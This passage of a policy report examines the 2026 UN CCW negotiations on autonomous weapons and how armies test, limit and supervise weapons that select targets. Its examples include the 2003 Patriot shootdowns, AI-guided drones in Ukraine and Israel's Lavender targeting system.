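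He also said he had dropped the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Brazil hoped that later talks would deal with the subject. Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of autonomous weapons being diverted to other users.

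Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but it does not attribute each cut to a particular government. Israel also asked to separate ethical considerations from the chain of command because it found the combination confusing, though its proposed wording would have removed the ethical considerations. It wanted the text to refer only to IHL. The United States proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", and several other delegations said they could support that wording.

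If the adopted text follows the chair's summary, this phrase makes the result less narrow than Human Rights Watch suggests. Norway understood the phrase to include human rights law to the extent that this law applies in war. Neither version would protect people from armed police robots in peacetime.

US officials described their concern as technical. They said the text had to state legal principles accurately and mark clearly which provisions were not law, particularly because the negotiating countries had joined different treaties. This concern explains the arguments over "must" and "shall" better than it explains the removal of references to ethics, which nobody could have mistaken for existing rules of IHL.

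At least one more provision may have been dropped in the final hours. Türkiye's statement that afternoon referred to a paragraph on mission parameters. The following week, France's list of missing elements included limits on a system's ability to modify those parameters, as well as legal reviews of modified weapons. The limits matter most for systems that keep learning after activation.

In the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that accepting anything weaker than the draft would undo 12 years of progress, but after the adoption it called the reduced text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Austria and Switzerland reached a similar conclusion. Because the elements were not binding, these governments cared less about what the text omitted than about whether they could start negotiating a treaty in November.

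### How one state can block the rest

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single party formally objects. By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. This majority of about 55 per cent was not enough under the consensus rule.

Consensus also affects what goes into a text. A government content with no agreement can demand deletions from those that want one, and states can agree more easily to remove a disputed sentence than to improve it. Before the November conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch accused some states of "weaponizing" the procedure against progress (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). But the same procedure helps keep the major military powers in the talks, because none of them can be outvoted. Japan and India both cited those powers' participation as a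 reason to continue in the CCW.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted it to give negotiators one year to conclude a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The proposal failed. A year earlier, Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* had warned that Russia, the United States or others might well veto negotiations, or insist on negotiating something other than a legal instrument.

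The dispute centred on the verb "negotiate". Some delegations objected to it, the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the replacement as "develop", while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used "elaborate". The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate for the group of experts to prepare an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

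Nakamitsu called this "a significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states were applying the convention's existing rules, at a time when civilian casualties were rising.

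The word "elaborate" leaves open the possibility of a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted a binding one in 2024. In 2002 the members of the CCW also agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded shells and other remnants of war without settling its legal status in advance, and in 2003 they adopted a protocol that binds the states that join it.

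The new mandate therefore goes further than the old one, which was limited to elements. Its weakness is that the states that objected to "negotiate" in 2026 can also object to a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters of a treaty can likewise object to a weak text. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China were willing to accept a proposed CCW protocol on cluster munitions, but about 50 states rejected it because they thought it would legitimise weapons that many of them had already banned.

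### Where governments stand

RTS reported that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. They differ in how much other work they want. At the September meeting, Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions and that the group should remain "a forum for discussions". Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce the harm that IHL is meant to prevent.

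The United States asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions and separate subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily about how they apply IHL to these weapons. Some of the gaps the United States named are real, though campaigners may see its proposal as a way to delay. One gap is when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it, which France also considered unresolved.

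China welcomed the September report and said it supported developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to everyone. Its position is probably further from the pro-treaty one than this suggests. In a 2022 working paper, China said states should prohibit "unacceptable" weapons and listed five features of such weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn and expand its own abilities. If a weapon must have all five features to be prohibited, almost any army could avoid the ban by making sure its weapons can be switched off.

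India wanted the experts to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. The United Kingdom favoured a new mandate that could attract broad support but did not ask for a treaty in its September statement. France said the mandate could provide for negotiations and offered to work on something that everyone could accept.

Among the governments that wanted to move faster, Austria argued that another round of deliberation would not settle what the experts had left open. Panama doubted that repeating the same talks was worth the cost, and proposed cutting them to five days a year if the mandate stayed much the same. Switzerland wants a binding instrument within the CCW but is open to combining binding rules with political commitments. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a Transformer article by a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace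 Research Institute, similarly argues that governments have options between a treaty and nothing. For instance, they could begin commitments on testing and training before a treaty enters into force, although they could also abandon those commitments more easily than a treaty.

Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). More than 70 had said so by August 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), and 76 by September.

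The UN General Assembly, where the majority decides, has moved in the same direction since 2023.

| Year | Main request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 152, in the full Assembly |
| 2024 | Informal talks in New York | 166, in the full Assembly |
| 2025 | That the CCW complete the elements with a view to future negotiations | 156, in the First Committee |
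| 2026 | Negotiation of an instrument | 163, in the First Committee |

The 2023 resolution was the General Assembly's first on autonomous weapons (Project Ploughshares, *A first-ever resolution on autonomous weapons*). Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024) describes the next one, adopted on 2 December 2024, as an attempt to advance slow-moving talks. The resolution brought all UN members together in New York to discuss these weapons, but only for two days. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* attributes the two-day limit to pressure from states that did not want talks outside the CCW.

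The totals are not strictly comparable, because some countries miss the committee vote or the later vote in the full Assembly. Support stayed at around 150 to 165 states while the resolutions went from requesting a report to calling for negotiations. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, but against the call for negotiations in October 2026.

States also find it easier to vote for negotiations in New York than to take a position in Geneva. Fewer than half of the 163 states that backed negotiations in October had joined the group of 76 by September. Some are not parties to the CCW, and others may support a treaty in general but not be ready to negotiate on this text.

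### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for landmines. In May 1996 CCW members strengthened their protocol on mines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. The willing states negotiated it under rules that allowed a vote if consensus failed, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997.

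The same happened with cluster munitions. At the CCW's review conference in 2006, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed negotiating a binding instrument in a paper that Human Rights Watch reproduced as *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. The conference did not agree. Norway started separate talks a few months later, and states adopted a ban in 2008. Austria and New Zealand were again among the proposers in November 2026.

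This route has a major advantage, because the most reluctant government can no longer limit what the others agree. Negotiators could restore the references to predictability and reliability, and could include the ban on weapons that target people, which Article 36 considers critical but did not expect the CCW to accept soon. A treaty can also influence countries that don't join. The United States never joined the mine ban but has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, although it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024.

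Its weakness is that the countries with the largest arsenals would probably not join. The United States, Russia and China remain outside both the mine and cluster munition treaties. Membership can also shrink when governments feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the mine ban since 2025, citing the danger from Russia. A country whose neighbour has large numbers of autonomous weapons might leave a treaty on those weapons for the same reason.

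Autonomous weapons are also harder to count than mines. A state can destroy its stock of mines in front of witnesses, but the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software setting. The capability test in the September text covers a drone that can be switched to autonomous mode, but checking what the drone can do might require access to its code. Türkiye declared that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, and many governments with arms industries would probably agree.

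Not every supporter of a treaty would follow the talks to another forum, either. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate in November, but cautioned against moving the discussion out of the CCW because separate processes could deepen divisions. South Korea and India gave similar warnings, and Russia called discussion in other forums "counterproductive".

Two other routes would bring in more countries than an independent treaty among like-minded states. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference, with all states invited, on a new protocol. The 70 parties that support negotiations would be enough to call one, but by custom the conference would still adopt its protocol by consensus. The other route is the General Assembly, which has no such custom. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and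 days later the Assembly adopted it with 154 votes in favour. China joined that treaty in 2020, but Russia never signed it, and the United States signed it but did not ratify it.

The landmine precedent best supports a narrow treaty. The 1997 ban succeeded partly because it covered only one class of mine. A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people would be similarly narrow, and would not require navies to give up their missile defences. Rules for the remaining weapons, such as how long a drone may search or how an army must test it, depend much more on the states that build those weapons. Two more years of CCW talks on those rules are easier to justify, provided the United States and Russia use the time to accept actual limits.

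## Controlling a weapon that selects its own targets

Armed forces already practise much of what the Geneva experts are trying to write down. Lawyers review an autonomous weapon, engineers test it, a commander limits its mission, an operator watches it, and somebody stops it if the attack goes wrong. The later steps depend on the earlier ones. For example, a commander who does not know how often a weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank cannot sensibly decide how large an area it may search. The early steps also matter more as radio links become less reliable, because an enemy who jams the link can stop the operator from supervising or recalling the weapon, while a timer would still work.

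### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that a committee, a single official or even a commander may carry out this review, provided they know the law and can follow the technical evidence. The reviewers need the weapon's specifications, its test results and the army's plans for using it, and they must examine its sensors and software as well as the warhead. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket to intercepting it.

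The reviewers can reject the weapon, approve it, or approve it on conditions, which are particularly useful for autonomous weapons. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works. If nobody can adequately explain or predict a system's behaviour, the conditions may have to be stricter, such as defensive use only or direct human control at all times. Reviewers consider only the weapon's normal or expected use, so an approval based on use in open desert is little help to a commander who wants to use the weapon in a town.

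Article 36 binds the roughly 175 parties to the protocol. The United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it to. Israel also reviews its weapons without accepting a duty to do so. The ICRC argues that every state has a duty to review its weapons because the Geneva Conventions oblige their parties to "ensure respect" for IHL. Buchan agrees, but considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36, because it covers only IHL and applies only before an army fields the weapon. Türkiye, which is also outside the protocol, extended its reservation about the word "must" in the Geneva text to legal reviews, according to the United Nations transcript.

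Few states are known to carry out legal reviews of weapons. Buchan puts the number at fewer than 20, a figure from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019). *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) described the procedures of nine states: seven in Europe, plus New Zealand and the United States. Both counts are old, and governments usually keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher. Even so, more than 150 states have a legal duty to conduct reviews, and outsiders have not seen them do it. Many of these states buy their drones abroad. Buchan quotes the ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews, under which a state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another state's findings.

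### Software that changes after approval

A review covers the weapon only in the form the reviewers examined. The ICRC says states must review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function or effects, including changes that result from machine learning. Buchan also requires a new review after a "material" change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count as material, but changing software that defends a state's own network so that it attacks the enemy's network would. Australia goes further and plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their life. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, which also keep changing after their first approval.

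It is hard to judge whether a change to image-recognition software is material. If engineers retrain a drone's software to recognise a new type of military lorry, they adjust the same network that the drone uses for every other vehicle. The drone may then start to confuse ambulances with lorries, and nobody could predict this from the size of the update. One practical solution is to test every new version on the same large set of images and send it back for legal review if it makes more mistakes on any protected category. The testing would be quick enough for an army that updates its drones often, but it would catch only the mistakes that those images can reveal.

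Lundgren and Wood (2026) conclude in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that weapons that keep learning after activation almost certainly cannot undergo the testing required before armies may field them. They also point out that a weapon can be autonomous without learning in this way. An army can collect recordings from its missions, retrain the software at base, then freeze it, test it and review it again. The weapon would adapt more slowly to new enemy camouflage, but commanders would know which software they were launching.

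### Testing

Engineers test the weapon on ranges and in simulations, ideally with the weather, terrain, decoys and jamming that it will meet in war. They measure false matches, in which the weapon treats something else as a target, and missed targets. They can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. If the weapon strikes only when its software is 99 per cent confident instead of 90, it will hit fewer tractors but miss more tanks. Somebody has to decide which balance is acceptable, and this choice affects civilians as much as many of the commander's later decisions.

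Showing that errors are rare requires a very large test. If a weapon inspects 100 civilian vehicles and mistakes none of them for a target, its true error rate could still be almost 3 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.5 per cent, engineers would need to test about 600 vehicles without an error, because a weapon with exactly that rate would pass such a test only one time in twenty (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05). To show that it is below 0.01 per cent, they would need about 30,000. The vehicles and settings must vary, because 600 pictures of the same van provide little more information than one. Snow, dusk and smoke may each need their own test. SIPRI (2015), the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that reviewing such weapons takes considerable technical and financial resources, and argued that states should therefore cooperate and share information.

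A weapon can also pass its trials for the wrong reason, as the husky classifier did. More trials reduce that risk for the conditions they cover, but the risk returns when the army moves to a new front or the enemy repaints its vehicles.

### Limits set before activation

People may have no chance to judge an attack after the weapon is activated, so the commander sets the mission's limits beforehand, based on the test results and what is known about the area, such as its roads, traffic, homes and enemy positions. The ICRC wants limits on targets, area, duration and the number of strikes, and wants armies to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

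The effect of these limits can be calculated. The following example is illustrative, and its figures do not describe any real weapon. A commander sends a loitering munition with one warhead to search for tanks. It wrongly matches 0.5 per cent of the non-target vehicles it senses, and during the mission it will sense 300 of them. It has a 99.5 per cent chance of correctly ignoring each one. If the errors are independent of each other and no tank appears first, the chance of at least one false match is:

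1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 78%

The commander then cuts the area to a tenth and the time to a quarter. If traffic is evenly spread, the munition will sense about 7.5 vehicles instead of 300, and the chance of a false match falls to about 4 per cent. The table compares this change with two others.

| Mission | Non-target vehicles sensed | False-match rate per vehicle | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|---|
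| Original | 300 | 0.5% | 78% |
| A tenth of the area, a quarter of the time | 7.5 | 0.5% | 4% |
| Forty of these smaller missions | 300 | 0.5% | 78% |
| Original, with a more reliable target profile | 300 | 0.01% | 3% |

Limiting the area and time here reduces the risk about as much as making the software fifty times more reliable, and a commander can set those limits in a minute. But an army that launches forty munitions to cover the original area and time brings the total risk back to its original level. The whole operation therefore needs a limit as well as each weapon.

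Another limit is to restrict the weapon to tanks, which should lower the false-match rate because tanks resemble civilian vehicles less than military lorries do. Limiting the weapon to one strike prevents a second mistake, though it does not make the first less likely. A drone with several bombs would make 1.5 false matches on average during the original mission, whereas the munition can make only one before it destroys itself. Keeping the weapon away from civilian traffic is the most effective limit because it removes the 300 civilian vehicles, but this is possible mainly at sea, in deserts and in places where the army can keep people out.

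### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats errors as independent, like rolls of a die, but a weapon's errors often have a common cause. Suppose it makes no mistakes in clear weather but wrongly matches half of all vehicles in thick fog, which occurs on one day in a hundred. Its average error rate is still 0.5 per cent. On 99 days the original mission would strike no wrong vehicle, and on the foggy day it almost certainly would. All forty of an army's munitions could also make the same mistake that morning, which the average rate would not lead the army to expect. A rule against using the weapon in fog would then protect civilians better than a smaller search area.

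Deception can make these weapons harder to control. Buchan describes how someone could alter the appearance of a school bus so that software takes it for a military transport. Decoys are more common. *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists now discuss them as a defence against drones that jamming no longer stops. A decoy is normally meant to waste the attacker's munition, but it endangers anyone nearby. An enemy can also send false signals that shift a satellite-guided munition's calculated position by several kilometres, and the munition may then leave its permitted area. The ICRC considers weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because of such interference.

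The surroundings may also change. If fighting breaks out nearby and 200 families drive away along the same road, the weapon will sense far more than 7.5 vehicles, even during a short mission. The calculation also does not cover correct matches that would be unlawful to strike, such as a tank parked beside a clinic or one whose crew is trying to surrender. The calculation is useful for comparing missions, but a result of 4 per cent does not make an attack lawful.

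### How many seconds an operator has

An operator who supervises a weapon needs to see what it is about to strike and to have enough time and authority to stop the strike. The ICRC wants designers to allow for this wherever feasible. It reported in December 2025 that, except for mines, people supervised almost all autonomous weapons in real time and could intervene.

The time a ship has to respond to a low-flying missile depends largely on the curvature of the Earth. A radar 20 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at a height of five metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about a minute and a half. At 850 metres per second, it arrives in just over half a minute. A last-defence gun with an effective range of 1.5 kilometres has five seconds to destroy the slower missile and less than two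 to destroy the faster one.

No crew can inspect and approve individual bursts of fire in that time. They instead decide when to switch automatic mode on and when to switch it off, for instance because a friendly helicopter is approaching. They can still supervise the gun effectively if they keep track of everything else in the sky, but they have little chance to correct a mistake about an object it has already engaged.

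### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can classify aircraft and missiles, then either fire automatically or wait for its crew's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing the three people on board.

Early on 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. According to the British board of inquiry, the classification criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radar missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working, and much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the air traffic around them. They had about a minute to decide, and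 they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes how an officer ordered the crew to ready their launchers in case they had to fire. Nobody gave the order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, and it launched its missiles as soon as the launchers were ready.

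People could have prevented both launches but did not, for different reasons. In Kuwait the crew could veto the launch but had almost no information that would have led them to do so. They may have trusted the machine too much, but even a sceptical crew would have had to guess. More time would have helped. In Iraq the people in charge did not realise that, in that mode, an order to prepare was also an order to fire. A clearer display and better training in the system's modes might have been enough to prevent that launch.

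After reviewing the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and had been designed for heavy missile attacks. But Iraq launched only nine ballistic missile attacks, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each attack, even a very small rate of misclassification was likely to endanger friendly pilots. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, but did not suggest abandoning automatic fire, which may be the only defence when many missiles arrive at once. The automatic mode was dangerous mainly because so many friendly aircraft were flying, and a commander can take that into account before anyone switches the mode on.

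### Stopping the weapon

An operator with a working link can order a munition to turn back, crash somewhere harmless or disarm itself. This works only if someone notices the problem, the order arrives in time and the weapon responds. If intervention is not feasible, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves the purpose for which it was launched.

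States have accepted precise rules of this kind for mines. A Hague convention of 1907 prohibits laying unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after those who laid them lose control of them. The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 requires that at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup mechanism, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. These time limits are far too long for a drone, but they show that states can agree on numerical limits that engineers can test.

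The 1907 rule closely fits the present problem because its time limit starts when people lose control of the weapon. Applied to drones, it would require them to become harmless soon after their radio link fails. Many armies would refuse, since they install AI in their drones precisely so that the enemy cannot defeat them by jamming that link.

### Drones that finish an attack without a link

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of how jamming changes control. The operator of a small attack drone normally steers it by live video until impact. Jamming can interrupt the video and steering commands, often near the target, where the enemy has placed its jammers. Engineers therefore give the drone a small computer that can steer the last stretch. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman, quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, says the computer compares the camera's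 images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly towards the target. He says it does not understand the situation as an operator would.

Engineers, soldiers and reporters on both sides of the front describe much the same technique, so the evidence for this use is strong. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that people still flew Ukraine's drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final approach. He wrote that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon if the operator has already chosen the target, but the operator can no longer call off the strike when the link fails. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover its last kilometre, and a child could walk up to the target vehicle in that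 time.

The evidence that drones choose their own targets is weaker. One expert told UNN that an operator could guide a drone to an area, where it would search for and identify the target by itself. The same article describes AI as selecting and recognising targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian drone units publicise. 24 Канал's *Бьют на 2000 километров*, published in October 2026, quotes the aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap, who believes that all of Ukraine's long-range drones now carry AI. He infers that pilots are unlikely to control the final phase, partly because the Starlink satellite service does not work in Russia.

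His inference is plausible, but it does not establish whether planners or the drone chose the target. An oil refinery stays in one place, so planners can select it weeks ahead and load its picture into the drone, much as the US Navy did with Tomahawk cruise missiles in the 1980s. A drone that searches a road for fuel lorries has to pick one itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Reports that a drone "uses AI" rarely distinguish between these cases.

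The same uncertainty affects the evidence about Russia. In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described a Russian Molniya drone that had struck a Ukrainian facility. *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that it carried a camera and a computer but lacked the usual control antenna. The wreckage is good evidence that nobody steered the drone by radio at the end, but it does not show whether the computer selected the facility or only found its way to a building that Russian planners had chosen. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute, 2026) says that Russia uses drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep homing after losing contact with the operator. Its claims about drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose their own targets rely on reports from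 Ukrainian intelligence, which has access to captured weapons but also an interest in emphasising the threat.

In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, but it did not establish that any particular person had died in an autonomous attack. Anews said in November 2026 that public information often does not show how much people were involved in individual strikes. The attack on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July is unusual because investigators could separate the operators' choice of destination from the software's choice of aiming point. To do this for other strikes, they would need the drone's software, its target list or a record of the operator's commands, and an explosion usually destroys at least some of these.

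The evidence does establish that both armies have drones that people cannot always recall. In August 2026 an analyst from Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment told 24 Канал that Ukraine increasingly used drones able to complete a mission after Russian jamming had cut the link. The risk grows with the distance a drone flies alone. The expert quoted by UNN warned that on a 200-kilometre flight, an error could turn the drone against civilians or the army's own troops. A drone travelling at 200 kilometres an hour would take an hour to fly that far, and nobody could correct an error during that time.

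Armies could reduce this risk without giving up the protection that AI offers against jamming. They could allow a drone that loses its link to finish an attack on a target its operator has already chosen, but not to look for a new one unless the commander has approved a small area without civilian traffic beforehand. If it lost its target, it would crash or disarm itself. Under such a rule, the army would lose some successful strikes, particularly against moving vehicles far behind the front. Both sides also avoid jamming without AI by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot interrupt. The cable limits the drone's range and sometimes breaks, but while it holds, the operator can see the target and turn the drone away.

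## Approving targets that software recommends

Armies increasingly use decision-support systems to choose targets. A person still approves every strike, which meets the simplest demand for human control. Whether that approval is a real judgement depends on what reviewers can find out about each target and whether their commanders want them to reject any.

### From raw data to a ranked list

Targeting software starts with more material than people can read, such as satellite images, drone video, phone records and informants' reports. It typically turns this material into a list in four steps:

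1. It links each piece of data to an object or a person, for instance a phone number to a man.
2. It searches for features that known targets share, such as the outline of a missile launcher or frequent calls to a known militant.
3. It combines these features into a score.
4. It lists everything above a threshold that people have set, often with the highest scores first.

An error in one step carries through to the next. If a man gives his phone to his brother, the software may score the phone's activity correctly and still put the wrong brother on the list. The score required to put someone on the list is a policy choice, because data cannot determine how much doubt is acceptable before killing someone. An army that lowers the required score gets a longer list, usually with a larger share of mistakes.

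People can step in at several points. An analyst examines the proposal, a second officer may check the analyst's work, and a commander weighs the military advantage against the expected civilian harm. A pilot may also look at the target before releasing the bomb. But each later reviewer tends to rely on the earlier ones. A commander who carefully estimates how many neighbours a strike would kill will usually assume that the analyst identified the right man.

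The text that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026 covers only autonomous weapons. Its drafts called for steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, but that call did not extend to approving targets that software recommends. The duty under Additional Protocol I to do everything feasible to verify a target applies no matter who or what proposed it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point to a political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration is not binding, but it covers decision support and asks states to train personnel against automation bias.

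### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed public account of such a system comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They described two programs that the army used in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023: the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender, which marks people. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from intelligence data, then searched for those characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.

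According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had identified about 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, starting about two weeks into the war. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. That check would not catch a civilian man who was on the list. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man entered his family's home, where the air force often bombed him.

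The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) relies on testimony from the same six officers, so it does not independently confirm their account. It describes the earlier procedure, in which officers discussed whether a person was a legitimate target and a legal adviser signed off.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of this. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database". The IDF (2024) later published a longer description of its procedures and updated that description in October 2026.

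| Issue | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | It rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant | It organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and is not a list of people to attack |
| Identifying a target | For junior militants, officers treated the output like an order | An analyst examines the evidence independently, and an authorised officer approves the target |
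| Civilian harm | The army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Commanders assess every strike individually |

These accounts may conflict partly because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did during some weeks of the war. But the two sides also disagree about the software itself. The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In footage that +972 obtained, he described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the decisions.

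### How many errors the figures imply

The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If 10 per cent of them were errors, the list contained 3,700 people who did not belong to the armed groups. That is only about one in 600 of the people in Gaza outside those groups, so the software could have had a very low rate of false alarms. As with the Patriot in Iraq, even a very low rate produces many errors when harmless cases vastly outnumber real targets.

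The error rate may have been higher than 10 per cent at the peak. The staff measured that figure once, on a sample, but the officers said the threshold kept changing. On days without enough targets they attacked people with lower scores, and under a broader definition of a Hamas operative the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers. The Guardian gives pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. Islamic Jihad's fighters could explain some of the difference between those estimates and the 37,000 people on the list, and the estimates may have been too low, but a looser threshold would also explain it.

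The sample also tested only whether people belonged to a group, not whether the man holding the phone was the man on the list. One officer said most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

### What later reporting established

In December 2024 the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select or vet targets, according to Country News. The investigation found that the army used up its database of vetted targets, switched to a new AI system to find more, and fired about 30,000 munitions into Gaza in seven weeks (Israel Hayom, 2024). The military acknowledged it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law. The same month, the Washington Post reported that Habsora could quickly generate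 hundreds of additional targets (reprinted in the NZ Herald).

These investigations firmly establish that the IDF used AI to keep up the supply of targets and loosened its rules on civilian harm. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) had already noted that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The 20-second check is less certain. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, consider the claim that officers had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. The officers' accounts of the timing are also hard to reconcile. They said the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one of them said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. If both statements are accurate, the loosest form of approval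 may have applied to fewer strikes than the headline figures suggest.

The most serious criticism concerns the choices people made about the threshold and about how many civilians a strike could kill, so it does not depend on the 20 seconds. If the army did allow 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, a more careful analyst could have prevented some mistaken identifications but could not have changed that limit.

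### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, is the main US targeting program. It combines imagery, sensor readings and other intelligence in one interface. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people, matched the work of a targeting unit of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

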